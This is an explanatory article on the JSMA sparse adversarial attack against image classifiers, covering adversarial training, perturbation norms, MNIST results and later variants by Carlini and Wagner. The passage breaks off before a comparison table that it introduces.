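# The JSMA sparse attack and the fragility of adversarially trained classifiers to it

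## Adversarial examples, norms and adversarial training

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues published in 2015, changes a few of a neural-network classifier's input values by a large amount to make it misclassify the input. Adversarial training, the usual defence against attacks on classifiers, instead prepares a network for small changes spread over all the input values. Whether this defence also works against JSMA depends a good deal on how one measures the size of a change.

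A classifier takes a list of numbers, its features, and returns one score per class. In an image the features are brightness values, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw scores are the logits, and a function named softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The margin is the logit of the true class minus the highest other logit, so it is 2 here if the first class is correct. A negative margin means the classifier is wrong. To make the margin negative, most attackers use a gradient, which is the list of derivatives of some output (such as a logit or the training loss) with respect to each feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed. The gradient is accurate for tiny changes but only a rough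 estimate for large ones, such as those JSMA makes.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although a person would still give it the original label. In the survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) define the attacker's task as minimising the distance between the original and an input that receives a different label, with every feature still inside its valid range. Many tests instead fix the largest change allowed and check whether any change within that limit causes an error. Yuan, He and colleagues also require that people barely notice the change. That requirement suits small shifts better than a handful of pixels that jump from black to white, where it is more useful to check whether the picture still shows the same thing.

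The survey also distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. It further separates targeted attacks, which aim for one chosen wrong class, from untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong class. The original JSMA is a white-box, targeted attack.

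Researchers report an attack's results as either a success rate or robust accuracy. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack reaches its goal. Robust accuracy, as *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) defines it, is the percentage of all evaluation inputs that the model classifies correctly and the attack fails to break, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an untargeted attack breaks 600 of those, the success rate is 67% and the robust accuracy is 30%. With targeted attacks, the success rate can be low even when robust accuracy is zero. On a ten-class problem, each image has nine possible wrong targets. If the attack tries all nine on every image and succeeds with exactly one, its success rate is 11%, but robust accuracy is zero because no image withstands every attempt. Papers on JSMA mostly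 report targeted success rates, which can't be converted into robust accuracy without the results for each image.

Robust accuracy is also an upper bound, because it counts the inputs that a particular attack failed to break, and a better attack may break more of them.

### Measuring a change

Write the change as a list δ with one entry per feature. Four measures of its size are in common use:

- l0 is the number of entries that are not zero.
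- l1 is the sum of their absolute values.
- l2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary straight-line distance.
- l-infinity is the largest absolute value of any single entry.

Strictly, l0 is not a norm, since doubling a change leaves its l0 size the same, but it is still called one. An example with four features shows how much the choice of norm matters.

| Change | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
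|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The first change is nine times as large as the second in l-infinity but a quarter of the size in l0. An attacker with an l-infinity limit of 0.1 can make only the second change, while an attacker who may alter only one feature can make only the first. Attacks that limit how many features change but not how far each one moves are called sparse or l0 attacks, and the limit is their budget k.

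Two papers that report k = 20 for the same model can describe quite different attacks, because k counts pixels in some papers and features in others. A greyscale pixel is one feature, but a colour pixel has three, for red, green and blue. On a colour image, a budget of 20 pixels therefore lets the attacker alter up to 60 features, while a budget of 20 features might cover as few as seven pixels or as many as 20.

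Almost all the experiments use one of four image collections:

- MNIST: handwritten digits in greyscale, ten classes, 28 × 28 pixels, hence 784 features.
- SVHN (Street View House Numbers): colour photographs of digits on houses, ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 colour images of animals and vehicles, ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels, hence 1,024 pixels and 3,072 features.
- ImageNet: more than 14 million photographs, of which attack papers usually test on a small part, with 1,000 classes and about 50,000 pixels per image at the common input size.

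### Training on worst cases

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss L small on average over pairs of an input x and its label y. Adversarial training puts an opponent inside the average. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

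where S is the set of allowed changes. In their experiments S holds every change whose l-infinity size is at most some radius ε. The inner maximum is an attack: for the current weights, find the allowed change that hurts most. The outer minimum is training, on the altered inputs instead of the originals. If the inner loss ends up small for every example, then no change in S fools the network on those examples. The objective promises nothing about changes outside S.

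No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so the method needs a search. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD), which starts from a random point inside the allowed set and repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left( x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right) \right)$$

Here α is the step size, sgn replaces each derivative by +1 or −1, and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed point. Suppose the original input is (0.50, 0.20, 0.95, 0.40), the radius is 0.10, the step size is 0.04, and the current point is (0.58, 0.14, 0.97, 0.40). The gradient of the loss there is (2.0, −0.3, 0.01, −1.1). Its signs are (+, −, +, −), so the step leads to (0.62, 0.10, 1.01, 0.36). The first feature is now 0.12 from its original value, which exceeds the radius, so the projection moves it back to 0.60. The third is above the valid range,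 so the projection lowers it to 1.00. The new point is (0.60, 0.10, 1.00, 0.36).

The third feature's derivative was 200 times smaller than the first's, yet the step moved both features by 0.04 before the projection. Taking signs discards the differences in size between derivatives, which is sensible when the attacker may change every feature by up to ε and there is no penalty for changing more of them. JSMA instead ranks features by their derivatives to pick a few to change.

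The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a version of the inner search that takes less computation, because it makes a single step of full size ε from the original input. Early adversarial training mostly used FGSM examples, and it does not work at large radii. Mądry and colleagues found that the network overfits to the narrow set of examples that FGSM produces and has no resistance to PGD. FGSM does less harm at small radii, where the loss is often close to linear around each input and one step lands about where many steps would. A weak test can miss the failure even when it is total. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a CIFAR-10 network trained with FGSM at radius 12/255 classifies 80.23% of clean images correctly and 0.00% under AutoAttack, the usual test of l-infinity and l2 robustness. *LipShiFT* (2025) describes AutoAttack as an ensemble of four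 attacks: two forms of PGD that need no hand-set step size, one attack that searches for the smallest harmful change, and one black-box attack.

Later single-step methods partly fix this problem. N-FGSM, which adds random noise before the step, kept 30.17% accuracy in the same test at 12/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is harder than CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports 22.68% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM and 23.78% for ten-step PGD training at the smallest radius it covers. At the largest radius, N-FGSM falls to 0.00% and PGD training to 4.13%. Several older tests of "adversarially trained" models used networks trained on single-step examples, and a JSMA success against such a network is weak evidence about PGD training.

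### The 2017 results and the current ones

Mądry and colleagues trained one main network per dataset. On MNIST, they used a perturbation radius of 0.3 and trained with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, the radius was 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale (about 0.03 on a 0–1 scale), with seven steps of size 2. They then tested the trained networks with stronger attacks than they had used in training.

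| Attack on the PGD-trained network | MNIST, radius 0.3 | CIFAR-10, radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, same number of steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps from each of 20 random starts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. An ordinarily trained MNIST network with 99.2% accuracy on clean images fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone. The gain from adversarial training was large and, in 2017, new, but it required bigger networks. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and gave every image the same label.

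The case for trusting these numbers rested on an experiment by Mądry and colleagues, who ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. They found many separate maxima with very similar loss values and no outliers, and conjectured that a network robust to PGD is robust to any attack that uses only first derivatives. This is reasonable for attacks that stay inside the allowed set. JSMA uses only first derivatives, but it can push a feature to its extreme value, far beyond 0.3 or 8/255, so the experiment doesn't apply to it. Enlarging the radius to cover such changes wouldn't work because, as the same paper points out, an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into uniform grey.

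Later testing has lowered the original CIFAR-10 figure of 45.8% only slightly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that re-tests defended models with AutoAttack, lists the model of Mądry and colleagues at 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. It lists an ordinarily trained network at 94.78% clean and 0.00% robust accuracy.

Since then the best result at radius 8/255 has climbed by some thirty points. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, a study of what robustness costs in clean accuracy, puts the top RobustBench model at 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean. The newest entry on the board dated from 2024. The 75.28% comes from Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, who took a network that others had already adversarially trained, at 73.71%, and inserted an operation that flattens small variations inside it. (The "sparse" in the name refers to the network's internal features and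 has nothing to do with sparse attacks.)

The last point and a half deserves some caution. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that their operation masks gradients. It hides the derivatives that PGD relies on, which can make a model look more robust than it is. The improvement also appeared under a black-box attack, and most of it remained under an attack they designed around the operation, but they ran both checks on a much smaller network than the record-holding model. 73.71% is the safer number for what adversarial training achieves by itself.

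That figure comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their recipe closely resembles the 2017 one, with ten PGD steps of 2/255 per training image, a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy, a far larger network and 300 million synthetic images from generative models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still uses the same radius, step size and number of steps. Bartoldson and colleagues doubt that scale will solve the problem. Their fitted curves level off near 90%, and in a small study people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer looked like its original label.

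Robustness at this level also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel found an ordinarily trained network of the same or a closely related architecture for 96 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in the l-infinity track, and the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.59 points lower. His study covers four RobustBench tracks, three for l-infinity changes and one for l2. None limits the number of features an attacker may change.

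## How JSMA chooses and changes features (2015)

An attacker who may change only a few features must first decide which ones, and there are too many combinations to check them all. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives about 307,000 ways to pick two of them and more than 10²² ways to pick ten. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (preprint November 2015, conference paper 2016), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues replaced this search with a series of small choices guided by the network's derivatives. Their white-box attacker needs none of the training data. They believed that changing few features would make it much easier to attack inputs such as malware, which are harder to alter than images.

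### The forward derivative

JSMA starts from what the authors call the forward derivative. This is the Jacobian matrix of the network, which holds the derivative of every output with respect to every input feature:

$$\nabla F(x) = \left[ \frac{\partial F_j(x)}{\partial x_i} \right]_{i = 1 \dots M,\; j = 1 \dots N}$$

With M = 784 pixels and N = 10 classes, an MNIST network has a forward derivative of 7,840 numbers.

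The forward derivative is the derivative of the network's outputs with respect to its input. Training instead differentiates the loss with respect to the weights, and FGSM and PGD differentiate the loss with respect to the input. The gradient in FGSM and PGD has one number per feature, which combines the effects on all the classes. The forward derivative has a separate number for each feature and class, so an attacker can see, for example, that brightening a certain pixel raises the score for 8 and lowers the score for 3.

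The calculation runs through the network from front to back. If $H_k$ is the list of outputs of layer k, $W_k$ and $b_k$ are the layer's weights and biases, and $f_k'$ is the derivative of its activation function, then the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial H_k}{\partial x_i} = f_k'\left(W_k H_{k-1} + b_k\right) \odot \left( W_k \frac{\partial H_{k-1}}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each layer needs only the result for the layer before it. The method works for any network without loops whose activation functions are differentiable, and ordinary training requires differentiable functions anyway. Ten runs of standard backpropagation, one from each output, would produce the same matrix.

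Papernot and colleagues first tried the idea on a toy network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, which they trained to compute the logical AND of its rounded inputs. At (1, 0.37) the output is 0.11, and at (1, 0.43) it is 0.95. Both points round to (1, 0), where the correct output is 0, so (1, 0.43) is an adversarial example. The output rises with an average slope of 14 between the two points, whereas the derivative is small wherever either input is close to 0. The derivative therefore shows where a small change to the input will have a large effect on the output.

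### Scoring one feature

*Saliency maps* began as a way to look inside a classifier. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used them to highlight the areas of a picture that count for a given class. Papernot and colleagues turned the map into a tool for attack by scoring each feature on how well a change to it would push the classifier toward a chosen wrong class, the target t. For an attacker who increases features, the score of feature i is

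$$S^{+}(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} < 0 \;\text{ or }\; \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} > 0 \\[2ex] \dfrac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} \cdot \left| \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} \right| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of class j. A feature scores zero if increasing it would lower the target's logit or raise the sum of the other logits. Otherwise, its score is the product of the two effects.

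Multiplying the two rates favours features that both raise the target's logit and lower the sum of the others reasonably fast. A feature with rates of 3 and 3 scores 9, while one with rates of 5 and 0.5 scores only 2.5, although the rates add up to nearly the same total. A feature that raises the target's logit at a rate of 10 scores 0 if it also raises the sum of the others, even at a rate of 0.1.

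For an attacker who decreases features, both signs flip. The target's derivative must now be negative, so that lowering the feature raises the target's logit, and the sum over the other classes must be positive:

$$S^{-}(x,t)[i] = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \dfrac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} > 0 \;\text{ or }\; \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} < 0 \\[2ex] \left| \dfrac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} \right| \cdot \displaystyle\sum_{j \neq t} \dfrac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

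The 2015 attack uses only one of the two maps in a run, so it never brightens some pixels and darkens others in the same image.

### Why the attack scores pairs

Very few single pixels pass both tests, so Papernot and colleagues scored pixels two at a time. For a pair (p, q) they add up the derivatives of both pixels:

$$\alpha = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

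A pair of features qualifies if α > 0 and β < 0, and its score is −αβ. The attack selects the qualifying pair with the highest score.

"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" gives an example of why JSMA scores pixels in pairs. One pixel has a target derivative of 5, but its derivatives for the other classes sum to 0.1, and that sum must be negative for the pixel to score alone. Another pixel has a target derivative of −0.5 and a sum of −6, so it suppresses the other classes strongly but slightly lowers the target as well. Each scores zero alone. Together, their target derivatives add up to α = 4.5 and their sums for the other classes to β = −5.9, which gives a score of 26.55. Two pixels that each have a target derivative of 2 and a sum of −2 would score only 16 as a pair, so the attack would choose the first pair even though neither of its pixels qualifies alone.

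Larger groups would let more pixels compensate for each other's flaws, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A full MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels and about 80 million triples, and the attack has to score them again at every step. Later users of JSMA found that even pairs take a lot of computation on large images.

### Logits or probabilities

Papernot and colleagues write their formulas for the network's output probabilities but compute the derivatives one stage earlier, at what they call the last hidden layer. They must mean the logits, since they describe this layer as having ten neurons, one per digit. Carlini and Wagner read it the same way in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) and named this version JSMA-Z. They called the version that uses softmax probabilities JSMA-F. Papernot and colleagues used that version only when attacking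 networks protected by defensive distillation.

The stated reason for using logits is that softmax produces extreme derivatives, which make the saliency map less accurate. The derivative of the target's probability is

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t \left( \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i} \right)$$

On a clean MNIST digit, the network typically gives the correct class a probability of about 0.99 and most other classes less than one in a million. The factor $p_t$ then shrinks every derivative a millionfold or more, and in extreme cases they all round to zero in floating-point arithmetic.

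Using logits also makes the two sign tests distinct. Probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum of the other classes' derivatives is exactly the negative of the target's derivative. With probabilities, the two tests are therefore equivalent, the score is the square of one number, and the best pair is the two best single pixels. Pixels with derivatives like (5, 0.1) can occur only with logits. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, explain the use of pairs by the strictness of the test on the other classes, but they state that test for probabilities, where it adds nothing to the test on the target.

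It is doubtful that logits work better. Wiyatno and Xu ran both versions on an MNIST network without an effective defence and counted the pixels changed to reach the easiest target class. Both versions always succeeded, but the one using probabilities changed 17.9 pixels on average, while the one using logits changed 52.0, nearly three times as many. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 15.5 and 42.2 features. These averages aren't comparable with those of Papernot and colleagues, who used another network, limited the number of pixels and averaged over all targets. The logit version showed an advantage only against defensive distillation, which drives the derivatives of the probabilities toward zero.

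The formula above suggests why. The factor $p_t$ is the same for every pixel, so it doesn't affect which pixel ranks highest unless rounding wipes out the derivatives. The bracket weights each class by its probability. When the original class holds nearly all the probability, the bracket is roughly the target's derivative minus the original class's derivative, which is the rate at which the gap between them closes. The logit version weights all nine other classes equally, including those with no chance of becoming the predicted class.

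That equal weighting can even push the attack in the wrong direction. Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) note in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* that a pixel can pass both tests and still lower the target's probability. Suppose the image is a 3, the target class is 8, and brightening a pixel changes the logit of 8 at a rate of 1, the logit of 3 at a rate of 4, the logit of 5 at a rate of −6, and no other logit. The sum over the other classes is −2, so the pixel qualifies with a score of 2. But the logit of 3 rises faster than the logit of 8. If the probabilities are 0.90 for 3 and 0.05 each for 8 and 5, the logarithm of the target's probability falls at a rate of 2.35.

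### The loop

The attack needs an image, a target class, an amount θ by which to change each chosen pixel, and a maximum distortion Υ, which is the percentage of pixels it may change. At the start all 784 pixels belong to the search domain. Each step then does the following:

1. Compute the forward derivative at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels in the search domain and select the best.
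3. Add θ to both pixels, keeping them within the valid range.
4. Remove from the search domain whichever of the two is now at 0 or 1.
5. Classify the new image.

The loop stops when the network assigns the target class, when it reaches the step limit, or when the search domain is empty. Since each step changes two pixels, the limit is

$$\text{max\_iter} = \left\lfloor \frac{784 \cdot \Upsilon}{2 \cdot 100} \right\rfloor$$

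In the main experiment Υ was 14.5%, which gives 56.84, rounded down to 56 steps. The attack could therefore change at most 112 pixels, or 14.29% of the image. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015), which some of the same researchers released in the same month, states the limit directly as 112 features.

Papernot and colleagues set θ to +1, the whole brightness range. The attack therefore turns each chosen pixel fully white in one step and permanently removes it from the search domain, which saves time because fewer pairs remain to score. They had also tried smaller and negative values, but the attack then had to change more pixels.

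The paper that introduced JSMA describes it as a best-first search without backtracking. The method recomputes the derivatives after every move, so later choices take account of earlier ones, but it can't undo a poor choice, which uses up part of the budget. The number of pixels JSMA changes is therefore an upper bound on the number an attacker would need. When it fails, a different set of 112 pixels might still have fooled the network.

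The score is also only a rough guide to the effect of turning a black pixel white, because it is calculated from derivatives, which measure the effect of small changes. Nor does it depend on how far a pixel can still move. A pixel at 0.9 can rise by only 0.1, but it is scored in the same way as a black pixel, which can rise by 1.

The published pseudocode has two further gaps. It removes a pixel from consideration only after choosing it, so a pair can include a pixel that was already white at the start, and that half of the step changes nothing. Combey and colleagues exclude such pixels from the start in their variants. The pseudocode also has no stopping rule for when no pair passes both tests, and Wiyatno and Xu added one in their variants.

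### Results on MNIST

The attack targeted a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers with 20 and 50 filters, a fully connected layer of 500 neurons and ten outputs. It classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly.

Papernot and colleagues began with ten images, one per digit, and set no limit on the number of pixels JSMA could change. It succeeded in all 90 attempts to turn each digit into each of the nine others. The easiest case required changing 0.26% of the pixels (one pair), and the hardest 13.78% (108 pixels). They also ran the attack on an entirely black image, once for each target. The results for 0, 2, 3 and 5 looked recognisably like those digits, so at least for these classes the saliency map selected pixels where the digit's strokes belong.

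The main experiment used 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets, with one attempt per image for each of the nine wrong classes, making 270,000 attempts in total.

| Source of the 10,000 images | Success rate | Pixels changed, successful attempts | Pixels changed, all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 97.05% | 4.03% | 4.45% |
| Validation set | 97.19% | 4.01% | 4.41% |
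| Test set | 97.05% | 4.03% | 4.45% |

A change of 4.03% is about 32 pixels. The average over all attempts is higher because a failed attempt continues until it reaches the limit. The paper set this limit at 14.5% because a higher one made little difference to the success rate. The network did no better on the images it had trained on than on new ones. Each attempt took less than a second on a machine with a graphics processor.

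These success rates also imply that the undefended network's robust accuracy against a budget of 112 pixels was at most 2.95%. On the test set, 2,655 of the 90,000 attempts (2.95%) failed. An image on which every attempt failed accounts for nine of those failures, so there were at most 295 such images among the 10,000.

Darkening pixels (θ = −1) worked less well. JSMA again made all 90 conversions of the ten sample digits when it had no pixel limit, but in a larger run of 9,000 attempts it succeeded 64.7% of the time and changed 3.62% of pixels on average when it did. Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening pixels removes information the network needs to recognise any class. A simpler explanation is that an MNIST digit is a thin white stroke on black, which leaves few pixels to darken. The gap may also depend on the target. When Wiyatno and Xu set no pixel limit and counted only the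 easiest target, darkening with logits succeeded in 99.1% of cases and changed fewer pixels than brightening (44.5 versus 52.0).

### Which digits are hard to turn into which

The 3% of attempts that failed were spread unevenly across the digits. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, and 0, 8 and 9 were easy. This pattern fits an attack that can only add white, because it can draw the extra strokes that turn a 1 into an 8 but can't erase strokes to turn an 8 into a 1.

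Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack to find out why some source-target pairs were harder than others. Hard pairs took more changes to leave the original class, but after that, all pairs took about the same number of changes to reach the target. The researchers link this to the network's greater confidence in some classes. Pairs that needed more changes also failed more often, as expected with a fixed limit on changes.

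To put a number on difficulty, they defined the hardness of a pair with source class s and target class t as

$$H(s,t) = \int_\tau \varepsilon(s,t,\tau) \, d\tau$$

where τ is the success rate and ε is the average percentage of pixels changed at that success rate. They estimated it by running the attack with nine limits between 0.3% and 38.3% and adding up the area under the resulting curve. If raising the limit lifts success from 50% to 90% while the average change grows from 2% to 4%, that stretch contributes 0.4 × 3%, or 1.2%. Unlike a single success rate, H doesn't depend on one choice of limit.

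Computing the hardness measure H requires running the attack many times, so "The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" also proposes a faster way to predict hardness. This measure, the adversarial distance, is the share of features that score zero in the saliency map at the first step. In practice, the paper counts pairs of features instead of single features. A value near 1 means that almost no change passes the sign tests. Averaged over 1,000 images, the distances showed roughly the same pattern of easy and hard source-target class pairs as the measured hardness. The paper suggests defining a network's robustness as the smallest adversarial distance over many images and targets.

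That last step is hard to justify. The distance counts how many changes are available to JSMA, not how much any of them affects the classifier's output, and changing a single strong pair of features can be enough for the attack to succeed. The distance also has every defect of the saliency map, so a network could score well simply because its derivatives are misleading.

### Whether people still read the digit

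Papernot and colleagues recruited 349 participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check that people still read the altered images as the original digits. Participants saw original or altered images and said whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one.

On 222 unaltered images, 74 participants recognised a digit 97.4% of the time and named the right one 95.3% of the time. In a second test, 184 participants saw 1,707 images with varying numbers of whitened pixels. When the change covered less than 14.29% of the image, they recognised a digit in 95% of cases and named it correctly in 90%. Above 14.29%, correct answers dropped to 71%. In the final test, 203 participants judged 5,355 images in which the size of each pixel's change varied. Changes of up to 0.7 in either direction left accuracy at about the level of unaltered images, and full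 changes of +1 or −1 lowered it to about 90%. The three groups include 461 people, more than the stated total, so presumably some took part more than once.

The paper treats 14.29% as a threshold of human perception, but the data are too coarse to locate one. The images were grouped into five bands by the share of pixels changed, and the last band runs from 14.29% to 100%. Its lower limit equals 112 pixels, the most that the attack could change in the main experiment. Because the band is so wide, its 71% accuracy is an average over images just above the limit and images that are mostly white. Accuracy might start to fall well beyond 112 pixels, or somewhat before.

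Papernot and colleagues measured whether the digits stay readable after the changes, and most do. They also conclude that people can't perceive the changes, although they never asked whether anyone noticed them. Scattered white dots are easy for a machine to spot. The sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was always higher in the altered images than in the originals, and the researchers suggested this as a possible way to detect the attack.

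### What the paper left untested

In the paper's one small experiment on a defence, Papernot and colleagues added 18,000 JSMA images to the MNIST training set, trained a new network and attacked it 9,000 times. The success rate fell by 7.2% and the average change grew by 37.5%. If both figures are relative to the main results, the attack still succeeded about 90% of the time and changed roughly 43 pixels instead of 32.

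"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" describes its analysis of training on JSMA images as preliminary. This training was much weaker than the later PGD training because it used a fixed batch of adversarial images. No network in the paper had been trained on l-infinity or l2 attacks, so JSMA's 97% success rate was measured on an undefended model.

The original JSMA paper did not test colour images. *Distillation as a Defense* reported the first result on them, a success rate of 87.89% on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, compared with 95.89% on MNIST, with 900 attempts on each. The attack could again change at most 112 features, a tighter limit on CIFAR-10, where it is 3.6% of an image's 3,072 features. Carlini and Wagner note that JSMA counts each colour channel separately, so the 112 features may lie in as few as 38 pixels. They consider it unrealistic that an attacker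 could change a pixel's red value but not its green, and they count whole pixels in their own work.

All the paper's image results come from one small network with 784 inputs. Papernot and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to expect worse performance on larger architectures, but they didn't test any.

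## Revisions of JSMA and its first rivals (2016 to 2020)

JSMA rescores every pair of features at each step, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has about four times as many features as an MNIST digit but fifteen times as many pairs.

| Image | Features | Pairs to score at the first step |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28, greyscale | 784 | 306,936 |
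| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 4,717,056 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | about 11.3 billion |
| ImageNet, 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | about 36 billion |

Carlini and Wagner wanted to test JSMA on Inception v3, an ImageNet network that takes the larger of the two image sizes. They estimated that each step would take 2³⁶ operations, roughly the number of pairs if each is counted in both orders. They write that JSMA's success "falls off dramatically" without the pair search, but give no figure. Their reported 0% success rate for JSMA on ImageNet reflects a decision not to run the full attack.

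Scoring features individually requires only 268,203 scores per step, but the attack can then stall. In *Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks*, Césaire, Schott and colleagues (2020) plot a one-feature JSMA attack that runs for more than 3,000 steps on an ImageNet picture without lowering the probability of the original class. They attribute this to pushing each chosen feature to its extreme value, one after another. The sign tests may also contribute, since few single features meet the requirement of lowering the sum of the 999 other logits, but one picture isn't enough to tell which cause matters more.

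Only the version of JSMA that uses logits needs the computationally heavy search over pairs of features. In JSMA-F, which uses probabilities, the best pair is the two best single features, which the attack can find by sorting. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless listed both versions at 0% success on ImageNet.

### Repairing JSMA against defensive distillation

The first revision of JSMA came out of an attempt to break defensive distillation. This defence trains a network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T (usually 100), then switches back to the ordinary softmax at test time. The network compensates by producing much larger logits. Carlini and Wagner found that the sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482 on average. The ordinary softmax turns logits of that size into probabilities of almost exactly 0 or 1, whose derivatives round to zero, and JSMA's success rate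 on MNIST fell to 0.45%.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, made three small changes to JSMA. They divided the logits by T before applying the softmax, replaced the product in the saliency score with a difference, and chose one pixel at a time:

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \left( 2\,\frac{\partial \hat F_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat F_j}{\partial x_p} \right)$$

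where $\hat F_j$ is the probability of class j after the division by T. Probabilities always sum to 1, so the second term is zero and the rule just picks the pixel with the largest derivative for the target's probability. That explains why Carlini and Wagner lost no success by giving up pairs.

The revised attack succeeded in 96.4% of attempts on the distilled network and changed 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network it succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels, though it had been tuned for distilled networks. Distillation had stopped more than 99% of the original JSMA's attempts without making the network any harder to fool by changing a few pixels.

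It is unclear whether the unmodified logit version also fails on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner report that it does, because the inflated logits of irrelevant classes dominate its score. Wiyatno and Xu found the opposite on a distilled MNIST network, where their logit version always reached the easiest target, changing 37.1 pixels on average, while the probability version succeeded 0.1% of the time. Neither group limited the number of changed pixels, and the disagreement remains unexplained.

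### Carlini and Wagner's l0 attack

JSMA starts with no changed pixels and adds some until the network errs. The l0 attack in "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" works in the other direction, starting with every pixel free to change and ruling pixels out. It can't minimise the number of changed pixels by gradient descent, because that number jumps from one whole value to the next. Instead it repeatedly solves a smoother l2 problem:

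$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left( \max_{j \neq t} z_j(x') - z_t(x'),\; 0 \right)$$

The function f is the target's shortfall behind the strongest other class, and it reaches zero when the target catches up. Classes with no chance of winning don't enter into it, unlike in the logit version of JSMA. The constant c sets how much fooling the network counts against keeping the change small. The attack proceeds as follows:

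1. Solve the l2 problem with all pixels free, which gives an adversarial change δ.
2. Multiply each pixel's change by the derivative of f at the altered image, to estimate how much that pixel contributed to the fall in f.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value and freeze it there.
4. Solve the l2 problem again for the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution.
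5. Repeat from step 2 until the l2 search fails, and keep the last change that worked.

In each round, c starts at a very low value, such as 0.0001, and doubles until the l2 search succeeds or c exceeds a ceiling such as 10¹⁰.

Suppose three pixels have changed by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3, and the derivatives of f have sizes 0.5, 5 and 2. Multiplying each change by its derivative gives contributions of 0.3, 1.0 and 0.6, so the attack freezes the first pixel, which contributes least even though it changed most. Carlini and Wagner also tried the simpler rule of freezing the pixel with the smallest change, but the attack then changed 1.5 times as many pixels.

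They compared the attack with both versions of JSMA on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with no limit on the number of changes. The table gives the average number of changes for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest one.

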